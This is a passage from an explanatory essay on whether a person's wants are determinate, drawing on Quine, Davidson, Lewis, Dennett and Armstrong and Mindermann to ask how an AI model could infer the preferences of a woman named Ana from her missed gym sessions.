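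Some artificial systems do work like this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe AI characters that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each character combined a language model with a file of sentences recording its observations, plans and goals. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in its file, and it invited other residents. An observer who wondered whether it wanted a party or just company could check the file. Nobody has found such a file in a brain. Even in Smallville, the observer has to assume that what the character wants is set by the sentence in the file and not by the habits of the underlying language model.

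### Quine's foreign physicist

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that some questions about what a person believes have no answer. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, starts with two theories of physics, A and B, that contradict each other but fit every possible observation. He then imagines a linguist translating the work of a physicist who speaks an unknown language. The linguist can match simple reports, such as "there's a rabbit", to what is happening nearby. For the theoretical sentences, the main test of a translation is whether it implies the right reports, and translations into A and into B may pass that test equally well. So even a linguist who accepts A can interpret the physicist as believing either A or B.

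New experiments can't help, because both theories fit all the data. Questioning the physicist can't help either, because the answers are in the language the linguist is trying to translate. Quine adds that the problem is "not one of hidden facts" that brain science might uncover. He doubts that it even means anything to ask which theory the physicist really believes. If both translations are about equally simple, the linguist will use whichever one came to mind first. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains that, on this view, there are no meanings to find. In *Quine's Indeterminacy*, George says the doctrine is that if one way of assigning meanings to a person's sentences is correct, many others are equally correct.

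The argument is conditional, which limits what it shows about Ana. Quine says that readers need to accept indeterminacy in translation only as far as they accept that observation does not settle which physical theory is true. His argument is also about beliefs and sentences, so applying it to wants extends it. An observer of Ana would be in the linguist's position only if no question, and no change in her circumstances, could distinguish between two accounts of her. Most disagreements about a missed Thursday could be tested in one of these ways. For example, if she had stayed at home because of a false belief, correcting it would probably change what she did.

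### Interpretation by principles

Donald Davidson developed Quine's ideas into a theory of how to interpret people. *A New Approach to Charity* recounts that his basic evidence is which sentences a speaker accepts as true. The interpreter works out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, using the principle of charity, which is the assumption that the speaker is mostly right. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's view that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them. He thinks two successful interpretations differ only in how they describe the same facts, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do.

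David Lewis asks a similar question in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what each part of him would do in other circumstances, and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposes six principles to answer this.

| Principle | What it requires | Example with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and training | She wants to be healthy, as most people do |
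| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | If she trains, she expects training to be better than staying in |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes fit a shared practice of speaking truthfully | She tries to say "I'm at the gym" only when she is |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences | "Gym" works the same way in her new sentences as in her old ones |
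| Manifestation | What he would say normally shows what he believes | If she would say that the gym is open, she believes it |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same in his language and in the interpreter's | Translating what she says doesn't change what she wants |

Lewis regards these principles as common sense, and thinks that together they define what beliefs and desires are. He excludes specialised scientific findings because including them would change the subject. He prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from Charity and Rationalization before interpreting Karl's language.

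The principles work well against Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate accounts. If Ana wanted to be unfit and got everything wrong, she would violate Rationalization almost every evening. If she wanted exactly what she did each evening, she would satisfy Rationalization perfectly but fit poorly with Charity, because few people would specifically want to miss those Thursdays. The principles are less help in telling a weak want from a lapse, because interpreters have experienced both themselves.

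Lewis accepts that a person's wants can be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and different compromises between them give different answers. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he doesn't believe that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles, a position he calls a credo.

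Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, judges interpretations by how well they work for a person's whole kind. He compares people to mass-produced calculators. If a certain hardware state normally means that a particular number is in register 17, then a faulty calculator in that state also has the number stored, even if it doesn't behave as though it does. Similarly, Ana might want to be fit even if nothing in her own behaviour suggests it, because her brain is in the state that amounts to this want in people generally. An assistant could then use evidence about other people to learn what she wants. But it would need to know whether her kind is all humans or some narrower group, and Lewis accepts that this question may have no clear answer.

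### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett allows more room for conflicting interpretations than Davidson or Lewis does. He starts with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of bars with a few errors, saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the errors takes far fewer bits. Dennett calls a pattern real if it makes such a shorter description possible.

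Two people can find different real patterns in the same dots. Jones bets on the next dot using the plain bars, and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found a more complicated pattern that predicts some of those errors, so he allows for fewer. Both make money, and Jones may make more because his simpler method lets him place more bets.

Dennett then imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions. For example, Brown may predict that she will decide to kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. Suppose they make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, with these invented results.

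| | Brown right | Brown wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jones right | 800 | 70 |
| Jones wrong | 70 | 60 |

Brown and Jones are each right 870 times. If nothing about their 140 disagreements shows either of them how to improve, we have no reason from the record to think one interpretation truer. Even if Brown is right about the suicide, Jones can treat his own mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett admits that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before Ella acted. But an observer could have predicted the suicide earlier only by looking at details of her brain and body that both men had agreed to ignore. Dennett also thinks some interpretations are wrong. One sign is that their defenders need increasingly strange explanations, such as that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

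Dennett concludes that a person's behavior can contain two equally real patterns, and that an observer may choose between them on practical grounds. In 1981, he had called the chance of two interpretations of a human being fitting equally well practically negligible. Ten years later, he calls it a genuine and stable possibility, though he gives no real case. He also rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, because Fahrenheit and Celsius never lead to different predictions, whereas the interpretations of his two imagined observers, Brown and Jones, do.

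Dennett also has an answer to Fodor. He made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots most densely around five positions. He then picked small vertical strips at random and gave every dot in each strip the colour that most of them had. This produced fairly sharp bars, although he had not started with perfect ones. Similarly, language might make gradual and complicated processes in Ana's brain look like definite wants.

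One of Dennett's footnotes has an example closer to Ana's case. Two people predict everything a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Similarly, one observer might think Ana makes a mistake when she misses a Thursday, and another might think she makes one when she goes because she feels she has to.

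### Uncertainty or choice

If realists are right, an assistant should treat its models of Ana as hypotheses. It should give each a probability, update on evidence, and choose the action with the best average result. Suppose it gives a 90 percent chance that Ana's missed Thursdays are lapses, 5 percent that she only weakly wants to go, and 5 percent that she has a false belief. With the invented values from the previous section, fining her for each absence averages 5.8 points, asking a friend to collect her averages 3.6, and giving her information averages 1.1. The assistant should fine her, unless it can easily get better evidence first.

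If no model is the true one, the 90 percent can't be the probability that the lapse model is true. It might measure how useful the model is, or how acceptable people find it. The 5.8 then no longer estimates how good the fines really are for Ana. The assistant could still average across the models, but someone would have to choose that rule over the others, as with the ten models of a meal.

Averaging can still be right for prediction. In Ella's case, an observer who used both interpretations would be about 93 percent sure when they agreed and 50 percent sure when they didn't. This observer would need about 103 fewer bits than Brown or Jones to record the 1,000 outcomes. If the second interpretation took fewer bits than that to describe, having both would be worthwhile. An AI could therefore have good reason to combine the interpretations in its forecasts, but the combination doesn't show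 what Ella wants.

Lewis describes two ways to talk about a person's attitudes when the best interpretations tie. One is to attribute only the attitudes that all of those interpretations include. An assistant that did this might say that Ana wants to avoid injury, but that there is no answer about whether she wants a push over the missed Thursdays, and so do nothing about them. The more daring way is to attribute every attitude that any of the interpretations includes. Ana would then want both to be pushed and to be left alone, and the assistant would need another rule for deciding what to do.

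How to treat Ana's own answer also depends on who is right. If the question is factual, her answer is evidence. She may be wrong that a missed Thursday was a lapse, and her poor forecasts of her own visits would be a reason to doubt her. If the question is partly a choice of values, she may be the person entitled to make that choice, even if she forecasts badly, though the assistant should still make sure that nobody has misinformed or manipulated her. If she doesn't choose, her assistant's developers will, perhaps without noticing, when they decide which data and training method to use.

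### Steiner's argument and the realist reply

Steiner thinks people choose a model of a person by standards other than accuracy, rather than searching for the one true model, since hardly anyone accepts the most detailed model of herself as an account of what she wants. He thinks context tells listeners which model of the speaker lies behind "I like dancing", just as it tells readers that "they" means the workers in "the workers put down the boxes because they were tired". For Steiner, deciding which model to use means refining the standards for choosing, which include meta-preferences.

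A realist can answer that the ordinary rival models still differ about facts. Taylor (2016), in *Quine on matters of fact*, reads Quine as holding that there is no fact of the matter between two theories only if they are physically equivalent. Taylor argues that even if all their premises are granted, Quine's arguments establish only something strictly weaker. The models in which Ana has a false belief, a weak want or a lapse are not physically equivalent. They imply different things about what is happening in her brain, and about what she would do if she learned more or a friend came to the door. If several of them fit the evidence so far, that may only show that the evidence is poor.

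The realist can also accept that people choose models for a purpose. A traveller may prefer a road map to a geological map, but either map can still be right or wrong about what it shows. Similarly, someone may ask what attracts Ana, what she enjoys or what she judges best, and each question can have a true answer.

This reply is convincing about why Ana missed a particular Thursday, but it doesn't settle which of those true answers an assistant should act on. That question may also have a true answer if there are facts about what is good for people, but those would be moral facts, and measuring Ana's brain would not be enough to discover them.

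### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for normative assumptions to Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without a further premise. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient. Assuming too much is also dangerous, because a wrong model of what people want can lead to confident but disastrous decisions.

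One candidate is the assumption that when Ana regrets a choice, she probably acted against what she wanted. This counts against the account in which everything she does is what she wanted, because she would then have nothing to regret. It also counts against the account in which she wants to be unfit, if she regrets missing sessions but not attending them. But people also regret good decisions that turn out badly. Ana may wish she hadn't gone to the gym on the evening she sprained her ankle. A gym's advertising may make people feel guilty about resting. Anyone who adopts this assumption has to accept guilt as a guide to what they want, even though many people are trying to stop feeling guilty.

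Suppose Ana expresses regret after 80 percent of her lapses and after 40 percent of the evenings she misses because she doesn't much want to go. Each expression of regret then doubles the odds of a lapse, so three independent expressions raise even odds to 8 to 1. But if her friends have taught her to express regret 60 percent of the time in either case, her regret isn't evidence either way. Researchers could measure these percentages only if they already knew which absences were lapses.

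Another candidate is what Ana says after she has had time to think and access to information. This rules out accounts in which she wants nothing, or the opposite of what she says. But her considered statements may still depend on how someone questions her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions are reordered, and that they have blind spots about their own biases. Someone therefore has to decide which conditions a statement must meet to count as considered. Ana would also have to accept that her words can outweigh years of behaviour. Many economists, who infer preferences from choices, would resist this. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

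A third candidate is shared judgments of error, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share some normative assumptions. If nearly everyone who knows Ana thinks that missing a session was a mistake, an assistant could use this as evidence that she wanted to go. This again counts against the accounts in which she never makes a mistake or always does. But a community can also agree that a woman is making a mistake when she turns down a marriage or leaves a secure job, even if that is what she wants. This assumption is therefore riskiest for people who live differently from their neighbours.

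These assumptions can also conflict. Ana may regret her free evenings but say, after reflection, that she needs them, while her friends think she is lazy. An assistant would then need a rule about which evidence counts most, and that rule would be another normative assumption.

### Whether charity is such an assumption

Lewis's principle of charity looks like a normative assumption because, under it, Karl should desire what he ought to desire. Lewis admits that "ought" here means ought in the interpreter's opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His more careful version requires Karl and his interpreters to share some basic values that, given Karl's beliefs, would lead to roughly Karl's desires. It allows for differences in upbringing, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

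Some philosophers deny that interpretation must always be charitable. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, traditional sceptical doubts about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he thinks absurd. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, argues that charity applies only in the early stages of translation, and that even there it is just a case of a more general principle, that interpreters should attribute beliefs and practices that they can explain. On this view, an interpreter can attribute an irrational belief to Ana if something in her life explains it. Whether an explanation is good is mostly a factual question, so this principle involves fewer value judgments than Lewis's.

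According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, on one reading of Lewis's principles any behaviour confirms both Charity and Rationalization, and so they add nothing of substance. This is a serious problem for Rationalization on its own, since an interpreter can always invent a desire that fits an action. Charity does rule something out if the interpreter's values are fixed in advance, but not if the interpreter can adjust them to suit whatever Karl does.

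Charity can also be a factual prediction. People have similar bodies and needs, so an observer who expects Ana to want roughly what others want will usually be right, and can check that expectation against her behaviour. Charity becomes a normative assumption when two accounts predict equally well and the observer prefers the one in which her wants seem reasonable.

An AI also needs to know whose values to use when it interprets Ana. When Lewis writes that Karl ought to desire what "we" desire, he has human interpreters in mind. An AI that used its own goals instead would tend to find those goals in Ana. Its developers could tell it to use human values, but they would then have to choose whose, because people who disagree about how to live would interpret her differently.

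### What could change people's minds

Evidence about the brain could count for or against realism. Suppose researchers could measure and alter a person's brain in detail, and tested each account of her wants on her choices about exercise, food, work and friends. If as many accounts survived as Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks, the realist claim that one of them is true would be harder to believe. If only one account survived, and people recognised it as what they mean by wanting something, Quine's and Steiner's views would seem much less plausible for human wants.

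Dennett would have to reconsider if neuroscientists found a pattern that predicted people much better than beliefs and desires do and was nearly as easy to use. He thinks this is possible but offers to bet against it. Even a proven tie between two perfect interpretations could not count against Lewis's view, because he would take it as evidence of a missing principle. That may still be a sensible research strategy.

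Experiments can show how often good models of a person tie, whether new information breaks the ties, and how much people agree about each other's mistakes. If a tie survives every possible test, experiments can't show whether there is still a fact about which model is right, because the results would be the same either way. They also can't show whether Ana's judgment should count for more than her urges. The researchers who plan to fine people for missing the gym could ask their volunteers in advance whether being glad later should count as having wanted the fines. They would learn what the volunteers think but still have to decide whether to be bound by it.
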